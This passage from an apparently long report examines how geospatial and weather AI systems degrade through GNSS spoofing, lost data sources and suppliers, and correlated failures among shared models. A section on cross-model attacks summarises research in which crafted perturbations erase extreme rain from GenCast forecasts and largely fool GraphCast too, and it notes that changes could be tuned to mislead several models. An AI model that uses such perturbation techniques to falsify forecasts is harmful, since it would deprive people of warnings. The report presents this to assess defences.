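A drone that loses GNSS can no longer use satellite positioning to hold its place against the wind. Depending on its design, it may hover, land or continue with other sensors. Spoofing can steer a drone off course. If a false signal makes a drone on the correct route register its position as 200 metres too far east, the drone flies 200 metres west, and its operator's map shows it back on course. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas used false GPS signals to make a hovering drone descend, and armies now jam and spoof drones in war.

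Ships broadcast their GNSS positions to one another, so a ship that accepts a false position also passes it on. Software that looks for unusual ship movements may then track a tanker that appears to be crossing dry land, or miss one that is hiding its true route.

Weather balloons carry GNSS receivers because forecasters work out the wind from how far the balloon drifts. If a false signal steadily shifts the reported position by 600 metres over one minute, it adds 10 metres per second to the measured wind. A constant shift of 600 metres does not affect the wind measurement, because the balloon still appears to move at the right speed, and the location error makes little difference in a forecast model with grid points 9 km apart.

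Height errors can matter more, because temperature falls by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre in the lower atmosphere. A reading that GNSS places 500 metres too high will look about 3 °C too warm for its height. Comparing readings with the short-range forecast should catch a large jump in wind or temperature, but might miss a slow drift. If jamming cuts off the position instead, the forecast loses the balloon's wind data. Balloons are also unusually exposed, since at a height of 30 km they have a clear line of sight to transmitters up to about 600 km away.

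There is little evidence of actual harm to forecasts. The instrument maker Vaisala warns in *Safe & sound weather data* that GPS interference can make forecasts inaccurate, but it gives no figures and was promoting products to prevent the problem.

A drone whose positioning signal has been spoofed can take a genuine image but tag it with the wrong location. If the location is off by 50 metres, a damage map may mark the wrong house, or a commander may receive the wrong coordinates for a target. Change-detection software might compare the new image with an old one of a different street and report damage everywhere.

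Satellite images are less vulnerable to GNSS interference than drone images because the satellites are far from transmitters on the ground and software usually aligns their images with known landmarks. The same alignment can correct the location recorded for a drone image if the image shows enough roads and buildings. It works worst over open water, desert and flooded land, where there are few landmarks. A drone mapping a flood may therefore depend most on GNSS in the places where GNSS errors are hardest to correct.

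## What happens when a data source, a supplier or a data centre is lost?

Losing a data source, a supplier or a data centre usually makes geospatial AI worse instead of stopping it, because most users find some substitute. How much worse depends mainly on how much time they have to prepare and whether anything else provides the same information. In the cases below, users had anywhere from no notice to six months' notice, and most of the losses came from decisions, not accidents. There are very few public measurements of the harm.

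| What users lost or nearly lost | Cause | Notice | How long | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military microwave data, 2025 | Navy decision, explained only as "service changes" | 5 days, later extended to 5 weeks | Not lost, because the Navy changed its mind a day before the cutoff | Not needed |
| US weather balloon launches, 2025 | Staff shortages after budget cuts | None | "Until further notice" | Other balloons, satellites and aircraft |
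| US-supplied commercial images for Ukraine, 2025 | Political pressure | None | Days | Other suppliers |
| Planet Labs' images of the Iran war, 2026 | US government request | None | Three months | Free European images and pictures published by Iran |
| Claude in Pentagon systems, 2026 | Government ban after a contract dispute | Six months | Still banned after a September court ruling | OpenAI and xAI models |
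| A cloud data centre in Strasbourg, 2021 | Fire | None | Days to weeks, with some data lost for good | Copies held elsewhere |
| The US climate archive in Asheville, 2024 | Hurricane | None | Weeks | Little for some records |

### Military satellite data and weather balloons

Three US military weather satellites in the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) carry an instrument that measures microwaves. Microwaves pass through most clouds, so forecasters can see a hurricane's structure beneath its cloud tops. On 25 June 2025, early in the hurricane season, NOAA's *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025) gave users five days' notice that the supply would end permanently. NOAA then moved the date to 31 July. On 30 July the Navy centre that processes the data announced that it would keep supplying them, and UPI (2025) reported a one-year delay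 to the phase-out.

Forecasters therefore lost no data that summer, and there is no measured effect on forecasts. Estimates of what they would have lost differ. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, quoted by MeriTalk, wrote that the three satellites provide roughly half of the microwave scans forecasters receive. In a late July notice, NOAA (2025) called the programme "a single dataset in a robust suite" of tools. These can both be right, because a forecasting model blends many kinds of data and losing one may make little difference to it, but a person trying to find the centre of a storm under cloud has few alternatives to a microwave image. Halving the number of scans would double the average wait between them, for example from three hours to six. A storm that strengthens by 30 knots a day gains 7 or 8 knots in six hours.

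On 27 February 2025, the National Weather Service suspended weather balloon launches at Kotzebue, Alaska, immediately and indefinitely (*Suspension of Radiosonde Observations at Kotzebue, Alaska*, 2025). On 20 March, it did the same at Omaha, Nebraska, and Rapid City, South Dakota, and reduced launches from two a day to one at six other sites (*Suspension of Radiosonde Observations at Omaha, Nebraska, and Rapid City, South Dakota*, 2025). In April, it warned that it might cut launches at more sites. The agency's notices attribute the cuts to a lack of staff, which The Eyewall's *Weather balloon launch cuts* attributes to budget cuts and retirements.

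The Weather Service normally launches balloons twice a day from about 100 sites, so these cuts removed 12 of about 200 daily launches, or 6%. There were also unplanned gaps. By late March, Albany, New York, had missed 14 launches, all in the morning. But the national percentage understates the problem, because six of the nine sites with cuts are in the Plains and the Rocky Mountains. The Eyewall's map of one morning's launches had a large hole over that region.

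The thermometer example from earlier shows why the location of a loss matters so much. If n thermometers have independent errors, the typical error σ_a of the combined estimate follows from

1/σ_a² = 1/σ_b² + n/σ_o²

where σ_b is the typical error of the short forecast (2 °C) and σ_o that of each thermometer (1 °C). With two thermometers the estimate is typically wrong by 0.67 °C, with one by 0.89 °C and with none by 2 °C. Losing one of two raises the error by a third, but losing the only one more than doubles it. A balloon in a remote part of Alaska is closer to the second case than one in the north-eastern United States.

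Eight scientists, meteorologists and former officials said in ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches* that the cuts were a mistake, but none could say how much forecasts would worsen. In Inside Climate News' *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*, Alan Sealls, then president-elect of the American Meteorological Society, compared the balloons to the bolts in a steel-framed building, where nobody knows how many can be removed before the structure becomes unsafe.

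### Forecasts made without some of the data

Meteorologists can compare forecasts made with and without an observation, as ECMWF does, to estimate its value before they lose it. Weather centres have used these comparisons, called data denial experiments, with physics-based models for decades, according to *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023).

Developers of AI systems now also test what happens when an instrument's data is left out. *FuXi Weather* (2024), which presents an AI system that produces forecasts from satellite data, describes two versions of this test. In one, the researchers left out an instrument but still gave the system a six-hour forecast made with all the data. That forecast contains information from the missing instrument, so this version probably understates the effect of a permanent loss. The other version did not use that forecast.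 In *FuXiWeather2* (2026), researchers left out instruments throughout a repeating cycle of data assimilation and forecasting, so errors could build up as they would in reality. Removing any satellite instrument generally made the analysis less accurate.

Another AI model, OMG-HD, forecasts directly from observations. *OMG-HD* (2024) reports a relatively minor drop in accuracy when its developers randomly removed between 5% and 50% of the weather stations from the model's input. The model still beat HRRR, a detailed physics-based model from NOAA, except on temperature and wind at one to two and nine to twelve hours ahead. Random removal is a mild test, though, because it leaves most of the missing stations with a working station nearby, whereas a real loss can remove every station in a region or every instrument of one kind.

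HRRR was only a baseline in that test, so the result does not show that missing data degrades AI forecasts less than physics-based ones. Researchers would need to remove the same observations from both types of model to show that, which none of these experiments did.

The effect of losing a data source probably also depends on how the AI system was built. Gupta and colleagues' system gets all its raw satellite measurements from microwave instruments, so losing them would probably hurt it more than ECMWF, which also uses infrared measurements.

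Agencies would like to use AI models to run such tests cheaply, including tests of instruments that do not yet exist. This works only if the model responds to new information as the real atmosphere would. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested four AI models by giving them perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast and checking whether each model then corrected its other variables. It reports promising results for some of the models. GraphCast performed worst, and in one setting it became unstable until the researchers changed which part of the atmosphere they corrected. A model that doesn't adjust its winds when it receives better temperatures would understate the value of a temperature sensor, and an agency relying on it might cut the wrong instrument.

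### Satellite images of Ukraine and the Middle East

In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to its service for supplying commercial satellite images, including those from Maxar (now Vantor). It had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine a few days earlier to push the country towards peace talks with Russia, and agreed on 11 March to resume it. Ukraine still had other sources, such as the Finnish radar satellite company ICEYE. There is no public measure of how the gap affected Ukraine's operations.

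The restrictions during the Iran war lasted much longer and affected far more users. On 6 March 2026, Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, announced a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states, according to *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request*. It then extended the delay to 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, Shakil (2026) reports in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. The ban also covered images going back to 9 March, with exceptions only for urgent needs or the public interest. In early July Planet reopened access to about 250,000 images, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026).

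Planet was responding to a government request meant to keep Iran from using the pictures to attack US and allied forces. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the researcher Ollie Ballinger argues that companies find such requests hard to refuse because the US government is their biggest customer. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing limits on who could buy images of conflict areas. The effect on customers was much the same whether the cause was political pressure or company policy.

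A damage-mapping model needs an image taken after the event. Even the first delay of four days would have used up most of the time in which rescuers can expect to find survivors under rubble. If the newest available image is from before the attack and someone runs the model on it, the map will show no new damage. Users will have no warning of the error unless the map clearly displays the date of the image.

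The best-documented substitute came from the Washington Post. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the newspaper worked out the locations shown in 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of the images against free ones from the EU's Sentinel-2 satellites. It counted at least 228 damaged structures or items of equipment at 15 US military sites. The method worked, but depended on what Iran had chosen to publish. Sentinel-2's sharpest images also have 10-metre pixels, each covering about 1,100 times the area of a pixel in a 30-centimetre commercial image. They can confirm that a large building has burned down, but usually not that a vehicle has been destroyed.

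Losing commercial images also makes it harder to check what armed forces do. Ballinger lists the Minab school strike among the events satellite images helped uncover. Several newsrooms told TheWrap that Planet's decision could significantly hamper their reporting (*Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*, 2026).

The dispute continued after the restoration in July. In November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that Washington had asked private companies to restrict images of the region. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that by 2 December companies were complying and the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry. The US space commerce official Kevin O'Connell pointed out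 that China could easily supply its own images of the same places. If so, the restrictions may hinder journalists and relief groups more than they hinder Iran.

### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

The US military began removing Claude, the language model inside Maven, during a war in which it was using the model. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not insert itself into the chain of command. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, Fortune (2026) reports.

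On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology, but gave them six months to phase out existing systems, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

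In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, acknowledged that forces were still using Claude in operations in Iran and that even starting the transition away from it would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). People familiar with the dispute had told Defense One (2026) that the military might need three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool onto its classified networks. Staff would have to change how they fed data into the new model and shared data with intelligence agencies, and check that the model behaved as expected.

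If the Pentagon had switched Claude off on 27 February instead of phasing it out, and had taken three months to replace it, Maven would have had no language model during the first 38 days of the war, when US forces struck 13,000 targets. Its map, data feeds and image recognition would probably have kept working, but officers would have had to summarise documents and rank targets in other ways.

WDEZ reports that some military staff resisted the change by moving slowly, and others prepared to return to Claude in case the two sides settled. One contractor called Claude "the best" and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers. But the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by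 October*). Neither account includes test results, and both the contractor and Michael had reasons to favour one side, so the change's effect on the quality of Maven's work is unknown.

Michael also said that Maven had moved to other models "months ago", and that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved too. The remaining 10% had therefore missed the 180-day deadline. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, since that model could also have fallen behind its competitors.

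Replacing a model brings risks even when the new one is just as good. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, who studies how people over-rely on machines, explains that experienced users had learned which of Claude's answers needed a second look. For a while after the switch, they would still look for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

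The courts have disagreed about whether the ban was legal. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one, in a separate case under a different law. The result made little practical difference to Maven, which had already switched.

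### A fire in Strasbourg and a flood in Asheville

On 10 March 2021 a fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's data centres in Strasbourg and shut down the others on the site. The services it took offline included ONDA, a platform for finding and processing images from the EU's Copernicus satellites. People who only needed the images could get them from other platforms, but those who had built their mapping software on ONDA had to wait or move it. Some OVHcloud customers lost data permanently because their backups were on the same site.

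In September 2024, Hurricane Helene knocked the main US archive of weather and climate records offline. Flooding cut the network connection to NOAA's building in Asheville, North Carolina, and the city water that cooled its computers, but the records were safe. NOAA restored its services over the following weeks. Daily forecasts continued because the Weather Service runs its models on computers in other states, but researchers and companies that needed the archive had to wait. An agency retraining an AI model on those records would have been delayed, while one using an already trained model might not have noticed the outage.

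Maven may be more vulnerable to a data centre failure than to the loss of a language model. It runs on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The military's classified systems normally run in different data centres from public websites, so an ordinary Amazon outage would not necessarily affect them. But if the computers that host Maven failed, users could lose the map, data feeds and target lists together, whichever language model the Pentagon used.

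## Why do shared models and shared data make failures coincide?

Failures coincide when systems that seem separate depend on the same data, software or supplier, or when they all perform poorly in the same situations. A backup is then most likely to fail when people need it. Most AI weather models were trained on ERA5 and start their forecasts from ECMWF's analysis. In a comparison of ten of them, the errors were so similar that averaging all ten helped less than averaging two independent models. A less accurate model can therefore be the better backup if it goes wrong at different times.

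### What one shared cause does to a backup

Two systems that each fail 1% of the time would fail together only 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent. To allow for shared causes, engineers split each system's failures into those that hit all the systems at once and those that hit only one. If p is the failure rate of each system, n the number of systems and β the share of failures with a common cause, then

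chance that all fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ

With β at 10%, two systems fail together 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.108% of the time, about eleven times as often as if they failed independently. The table also shows what this would mean for a weather service that makes four forecasts a day.

| Systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% (15 times a year) | 1% (15 times a year) |
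| 2 | 0.01% (once in 7 years) | 0.108% (3 times in 2 years) |
| 3 | 0.0001% (once in 700 years) | 0.100% (3 times in 2 years) |

Adding a third system barely helps, because it doesn't remove the shared cause. Halving the share of failures due to that cause, to 5%, would cut the joint failure rate for two systems to 0.059%. A service with two systems therefore usually gains more by making them less alike than by buying a third.

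The 10% is only an illustration. Nobody has published the real share for AI weather models. Estimating it would take a long record of failures and their causes, but ECMWF and NOAA have run such models operationally for less than two years.

### The experiment with 27 programs

Systems can fail together even if they have no parts in common. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two US universities worked independently from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

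Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

Different students got the same parts of the problem wrong without copying each other, because those parts, such as the geometry of points that lie in a line, were harder than the rest.

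Weather forecasts can fail together in the same way. Suppose one day in 100 is hard to forecast, and each of two models fails on half of the hard days and on about 0.5% of the rest. Each model then fails on about 1% of all days. Even if the models share nothing and fail independently of each other on hard days, both fail on about 0.25% of all days. That is 25 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all days, and nearly all of these joint failures happen on hard days. Hard days include those with record heat or hurricanes that strengthen suddenly, when people most need a correct warning.

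### What geospatial AI systems have in common

Physics-based forecasting is fairly diverse. The thirteen weather centres that contribute to an international archive of ensemble forecasts use different models, data assimilation methods and ways of representing uncertainty, according to *TIGGE at 20* (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026).

AI weather models have much in common, even when different organisations build them. In 2024 ECMWF showed forecasts from five, made by ECMWF, NVIDIA, Huawei, Google DeepMind and a team in Shanghai. Magnusson (2024), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, explains that all five were trained on ERA5 and, in ECMWF's tests, started from ECMWF's analysis. ECMWF also uses the same small variations in the starting data for its AI ensemble as for its physics-based ensemble.

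| Shared component | Who shares it | What an error or outage would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other instruments | Physics-based and AI models worldwide | Every analysis, though usually only slightly for a single instrument |
| ERA5 | Most AI weather models | Anything the models learned from it, such as hurricane winds that are too weak |
| ECMWF's analysis | ECMWF's physics-based model and most AI weather models | All forecasts that start from it, on the same day |
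| Model designs | Related models, such as GraphCast and NOAA's AIGFS | Situations that the design or training method handles badly |
| Anemoi | ECMWF and several European weather services | AI models that these services build with it |
| Geospatial foundation models | Everyone who adapts one to floods, fires or crops | Many maps that appear unrelated |
| Chips | Many AI developers, who depend on NVIDIA | Mainly the training of new models and the supply of spare capacity |
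| Cloud providers | Companies, disaster agencies and armed forces | Access to systems that have nothing else in common |

Imgrund and colleagues report that satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that weather centres assimilate. A faulty satellite can therefore affect both physics-based and AI forecasts.

An error in ERA5 is harder to notice, because developers also score their models against it. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports an error in ERA5's temperatures near the ground. Encouragingly, GraphCast helped researchers find the error even though it learned from ERA5.

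ECMWF and several European weather services build AI models with Anemoi, a set of open-source programs they develop together. A fault in the part that prepares training data, for example, could end up in all of their models. A fault in one model, AIFS, has already affected everyone who used it to forecast rain. Its first operational version had a problem with its rain forecasts, which ECMWF fixed on 27 August 2025, six months after launch, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

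Geospatial foundation models create this kind of dependence outside weather forecasting. NASA and IBM published one called Prithvi, which users have adapted to map floods and burned land. If such a model mistook some shadows for water, several agencies using adapted versions of it could map the same false flood and take each other's maps as confirmation. Nobody has published a measurement of how often models adapted from the same original make the same mistakes.

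Failures of chips and cloud services usually cause a visible loss of service.

Physics-based models may also become less independent of AI. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) describes an experimental version of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble that takes its large-scale weather patterns partly from AI. In 207 forecasts between October 2025 and May 2026, this reduced large-scale errors. But if the AI gets a large-scale pattern wrong, the hybrid will tend to get it wrong too, which makes it a poorer check on the AI.

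### How similar are the errors?

Averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors, but only the errors that differ. If N equally accurate models have an average error correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or 1.2. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

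In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation for ten AI weather models, including AIFS, Aurora, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They ran each model from 30 dates spread over the year and compared its forecasts with ERA5. The table gives their results for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, along with what the formula implies.

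| Days ahead | Average error correlation | Independent models that the ten are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 1.6 |

At seven days, averaging all ten would reduce the typical error by about 20%. Ten independent models would reduce it by 68%.

These correlations do not prove that the models share a defect. Garg and colleagues think much of the common error comes from the atmosphere, which nobody can predict perfectly. In the earlier example of a storm that could hit either of two towns, two models that both forecast the average wind would make the same errors whichever town the storm hit, even if neither had a fault.

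The correlation could also be higher in daily forecasting, where errors in a shared analysis would make the models' errors more alike. Every model in the test started from ERA5, and the researchers scored the forecasts against ERA5, so the starting data counted as perfect.

Choosing a model with a different design helps somewhat with small weather features. Below about 800 km, models of the same design family had more similar amounts of error than models from different families. Design made little difference for larger weather patterns.

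An average correlation is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Garg and colleagues looked separately at the freeze in Texas in February 2021 and Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, and all ten models tended to underestimate the most extreme cold. In forecasts made five days ahead, each additional standard deviation of cold increased the underestimate by between 0.34 and 0.56 of a standard deviation. A forecaster who saw ten models agree might have been confident in a forecast that was too mild. The study left out physics-based models, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

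No comparable correlation exists for AI models and physics-based ones. The closest evidence comes from blends. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, combined temperature forecasts for weather stations in Britain from November 2024 to January 2025. They used the AIFS ensemble, ECMWF's physics-based IFS and MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's detailed physics-based ensemble. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, for which

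score of the blend = weighted average of the models' scores − diversity

A lower score is better, and diversity measures how much the forecasts differ from one another. Two days ahead, diversity lowered the score by these amounts:

| Blend | Improvement from diversity |
|---|---|
| Met Office and AIFS | about 12% |
| Met Office and IFS | about 11% |
| IFS and AIFS | about 9% |

ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, and its physics-based model, the IFS, were the most alike. The physics-based models from ECMWF and the Met Office differed more, so a model's origin mattered more than whether it used AI. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues point out that AIFS was trained on ERA5, a dataset ECMWF made with an earlier version of the IFS.

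But the differences are small and come from one winter in one country. The blends that included the Met Office model were also the most accurate, but mainly because that model was the best of the three over Britain.

ECMWF (2023) noticed the similarity before AIFS became operational. One of its slides, headed "Same starting point....similar results", compared the six-day errors of the IFS and Huawei's Pangu-Weather for a forecast that started on 30 January.

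But AI models do add something new to a group of physics-based models. When *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) added several AI models to one of the blends the National Hurricane Center used in 2023, the blend's track forecasts improved by up to 5% at the longer ranges. The gain could have come because the AI models made different errors from the other models, because they were more accurate, or both.

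### Does an attack on one model work on another?

The attacks on GenCast and FourCastNet described earlier each targeted one model whose inner workings the researchers knew. If such an attack fooled only that model, forecasters could catch it by comparing the forecast with a second model's.

The only direct test of this comes from research on weather control. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) looked for small changes in the atmosphere that would reduce extreme rain. For comparison, they also tried the method Imgrund and colleagues had used to attack GenCast. They designed changes in temperature and wind to remove the rain from GenCast's forecasts of 219 extreme events in 2022, then gave the same altered data to GraphCast. Both forecasts were for 12 hours ahead.

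| Method | Result | GenCast | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues' attack | Predicted rain removed | 95% | 48% |
| | Places no longer showing extreme rain | 100% | 81% |
| Ueyama and colleagues' method, strongest setting | Predicted rain removed | 85% | 56% |
| | Places no longer showing extreme rain | 100% | 89% |

The attack removed only half as much of the rain from GraphCast's forecasts as from GenCast's, but that was usually enough to make the extreme event disappear from the forecast. A forecaster who used GraphCast to check GenCast would have missed the deception in about four out of five places.

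Google DeepMind developed both GenCast and GraphCast and trained both on ERA5, so an attack might transfer less well to another developer's model than between these two. The result could also differ for a forecast several days ahead.

Ueyama and colleagues tried to keep their own changes closer to how the real atmosphere behaves. Compared with the attack, these changes removed less rain from GenCast's forecasts but more from GraphCast's. An attacker could use the same approach to fool several models at once.

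Nobody has tested whether such an attack would also work against a physics-based model. Ueyama and colleagues note that such a model needs starting data in which wind, pressure and temperature balance one another. Changes that upset this balance may quickly die out, so a physics-based model is probably a better check than a second AI model.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) adjusted GraphCast's input data at 732 start times to make its forecasts as accurate as possible. This reduced the error in GraphCast's four-day forecasts by 62%. The same data reduced Pangu-Weather's error by only 21%, so much of the adjustment helped only GraphCast.

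In a follow-up experiment in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept a change to the starting data only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. Someone with copies of two models could probably design an attack the same way, keeping only the changes that mislead both. A second model whose details are public may therefore protect a weather service less than one the attacker cannot copy.

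### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose everything to a single disease. Researchers call the similar risk of many organisations relying on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if the algorithm is better than what it replaces.

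In one model, two employers hire from the same applicants. Each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate judgement. In some cases, each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it, they hire worse people overall than if both had relied on their own judgement. If the shared algorithm underrates a good applicant, both employers make the same mistake.

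Rescue teams could face a similar problem after an earthquake. Suppose two agencies each send a team to the district they think is worst hit. A shared damage map identifies the right district 80% of the time, and each agency's own map does so 70% of the time. If both agencies use the shared map, at least one team goes to the right district 80% of the time. If they use their own maps and the errors are independent, that rises to 91% (1 − 0.3²). Yet each agency would choose the shared map if it considered only its own team. If the district needs both teams, the shared map is better, because both go there 80% of the time, compared with 49% when the agencies use separate maps.

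Monoculture also changes how failures are spread over time. If 20 national weather services each make a serious mistake on 1% of days, they make 73 mistakes a year in total. If their systems are independent, two or more services fail on the same day about six times a year, and all 20 practically never do. If they share one system, all 20 fail together three or four times a year. The number of mistakes is the same, but when all 20 fail, no service can rely on a neighbour's forecast instead.

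Armed forces that use several language models may also have less diversity than they think. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by the formula above the three were equivalent to 1.2 independent models. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their estimates would still leave an overestimate of 11 points.

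Part of the high correlation comes from how Spiro measured error. Three forecasters who all give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors without sharing any bias. The models tested are also old, and none of the questions involved choosing targets. How much the Pentagon gains by checking one language model against another is therefore unknown.

### The case for sharing

A shared model may be better than anything its users could build themselves. In the first table, two systems that each fail 1% of the time and share a tenth of their failures fail together 0.108% of the time. A single system that fails 0.1% of the time is slightly safer than that pair, and it can't produce two conflicting forecasts.

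According to ECMWF, its AIFS model made fewer very bad six-day forecasts for Europe than the IFS between March 2024 and mid-February 2025. A small weather service that trained its own model to be different would probably lose some of that accuracy.

Shared systems are also easier to maintain. When ECMWF fixed the rain problem in AIFS, users of its forecasts benefited without having to find the fault themselves. If 20 services had each built a model, each would have had to find and fix its own faults, some with few staff. Widely used data also get more scrutiny, which is one reason researchers found the temperature error in ERA5.

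Dependence on shared data predates AI, since physics-based forecasting centres also share observations. But each centre does its own data assimilation, so one may reject a bad reading that another accepts. If several AI models start from one centre's analysis, that centre's decision to accept or reject a reading affects them all.

NASA and the Japan Meteorological Agency have produced alternatives to ERA5, reconstructing past weather with different models. Training on one of these would avoid some of ERA5's errors, but not those in the old observations that all three share.

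The case for sharing is strongest for countries that cannot afford a good model of their own. It is weaker for the large centres, which can run a second system and whose mistakes affect the most people.

### When is a less accurate model the safer choice?

A backup's value depends more on how often it fails when the main system has already failed than on its overall failure rate. For example, a system that fails 1% of the time could have one of two backups. The first also fails 1% of the time, but it is so similar to the main system that half of their failures coincide. The second fails 5% of the time, independently of the main system. The main system and its backup would fail together 0.5% of the time with the first backup and 0.05% of the time with the second.

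The main system and the similar backup fail together 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the main system and the different backup. The different backup therefore leaves people without a working system only a tenth as often, even though it is less reliable on its own.

This works best when the main system stops, because people then know they should switch. If it fails silently, they see two conflicting forecasts and have to decide which to believe. An agency could issue a warning whenever either system predicts danger, but it would then pass on the false alarms of both. If one gives false alarms on 2% of days and the other on 6%, the public could get unnecessary warnings on up to 8% of days.

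For a blend of two forecasts, the condition is more exact. Let σ₁ be the typical error of the better model, σ₂ that of the worse one and r their error correlation. If neither model is consistently too high or too low, adding the worse model reduces the typical error, with the right weights, whenever

r < σ₁ / σ₂

| Typical error of the added model | Correlation with the better model | Best weight for the added model | Effect on the typical error |
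|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.9 | 50% | 2.5% lower |
| 25% larger | 0.8 | 0% | None |
| 25% larger | 0.5 | 29% | 5.5% lower |
| 50% larger | 0.2 | 26% | 10% lower |

Adding a model whose errors are 50% larger than the existing model's can therefore improve the forecast four times as much as adding an equally accurate near-copy. But the improvement depends on how the models are weighted. If the added model's errors are 50% larger and have a correlation of 0.5 with the existing model's, weighting the two equally makes the typical error 9% larger than using the better model alone.

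The British experiment shows this. AIFS was less accurate than the Met Office model from one to four days ahead, but a blend weighted 80% towards the Met Office model and 20% towards AIFS was better than either model alone.

A weighted average of forecasts can still hide a danger that only one model predicts. If the less accurate model predicts a Category 5 hurricane and the other predicts a Category 2, the average may look like a moderately strong storm. Forecasters therefore also need to see the separate forecasts, particularly when the models disagree.

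A weather service might want a less accurate model, such as the main US physics-based one, if it starts from different data. In preliminary figures for the 2025 Atlantic season, the US model's five-day hurricane track errors were about 2.2 times as large as those of Google's model. By the condition above, adding it to Google's forecast would improve accuracy only if the correlation between their errors were below about 0.46, and nobody has published that correlation. But the US model starts from NOAA's own analysis, whereas Google's relies on ECMWF's. If ECMWF's analysis were wrong or missing, the US model could give the better forecast, even though it is less accurate on average.

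## Which backups exist, and would they work?

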